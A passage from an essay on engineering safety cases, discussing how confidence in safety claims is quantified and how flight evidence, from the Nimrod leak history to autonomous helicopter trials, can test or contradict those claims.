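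Multiplication avoids this error, but its result depends on how finely the argument is divided. Ten independent claims rated 0.99 each give an overall confidence of 0.90, and 100 give 0.37. If the authors split the same argument into more claims and still rate each at 0.99, their overall confidence falls although they have learned nothing new. They could choose ratings that cancel this effect, but then the result mostly reflects the confidence they wanted to report.

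Rushby describes himself as more optimistic about probability than the even-handed NASA report that his own report grew out of. He has good reason, since some parts of a safety case concern frequencies. A test can support a failure rate for landing software, and conservative Bayesian inference shows what follows from a stated belief about faults. A probability that the hazard list is complete has no comparable basis, because an assessor who gives it as 0.95 can't point to a set of similar lists of which 95% turned out to be complete.

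### Treating the claims as predictions

A safety case can also serve as a set of predictions that flight evidence may contradict. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory becomes more trustworthy by passing tests it could have failed. On this view, the engineers state what should and should not happen if their argument is right, and then look for exceptions. They don't have to prove that the helicopter is safe, but they do more than explain why they think it is.

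The Nimrod's leak rate was a prediction of this kind. If the claim of one leak in a million hours covered all the couplings on an aircraft, then even 100 aircraft flying continuously for a year should have had less than one leak between them. The fleet had 30 leaks in 1988. If the claim was about each individual coupling, the expected number of leaks is multiplied by the number of couplings on an aircraft, and the contradiction is less extreme. The Military Aviation Authority considers the claim far too optimistic in either case. The data showing this already existed when the claim was made, so no new flights were needed.

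Predictions are most useful when the team defines failure before flying. Otherwise, its members can defend almost any claim afterwards. They may decide that the wind was outside the operating domain, that the pilot took over too early, or that a refusal to land wasn't really a failure. Sometimes they will be right, but as the AACUS flights showed, the same record can contain no failures or several, depending on the definition. A useful prediction therefore specifies the software version, the conditions, the event that counts as a failure and the number of flights. It should also specify who decides doubtful cases, preferably someone who gains nothing from a good result.

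In-service flight evidence can quickly expose a false claim about events that happen fairly often. Suppose a safety case assumes that a dangerous sensor dropout occurs no more than once in 10,000 flight hours. If that is true, the chance of two or more in the first 1,000 hours is at most about 0.5%. Two dropouts in that time would be a strong reason to reopen the claim before anyone was hurt.

The approach also makes it easier to see when a successful flight programme has tested very little, because a much less safe aircraft would probably have completed it too. Confirmation bias is a particular danger because a team that wants good news can choose predictions that are almost certain to come true.

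Flight evidence can contradict a claim that an event is very rare, but it can't do much to confirm one. If a catastrophe should happen once in a billion hours, a single one in the first million would be strong evidence against the claim or its assumptions, but a million hours without one would be only weak evidence for it. An operator can't responsibly wait for a catastrophe to test the claim. For the Nimrod, the decisive contradiction was an accident that killed 14 people. Predictions about leaks, late responses and other precursors give an earlier warning, but their link to the catastrophe still depends on the argument written before flight.

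No search can prove that the hazard list is complete, but flight experience can test the claim. If the list is complete, nobody should encounter a serious hazard in service that isn't on it. The operator can compare every incident report with the list, and one clear exception would prove it incomplete. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 hours without an exception would support, at 95% confidence, a rate of new hazards below one in 1,000 hours, provided that people recognised a new hazard when they saw it. RAF crews and engineers knew that fuel could run back along the Nimrod's fuselage and get inside, but that hazard was not on the list in the aircraft's safety case.
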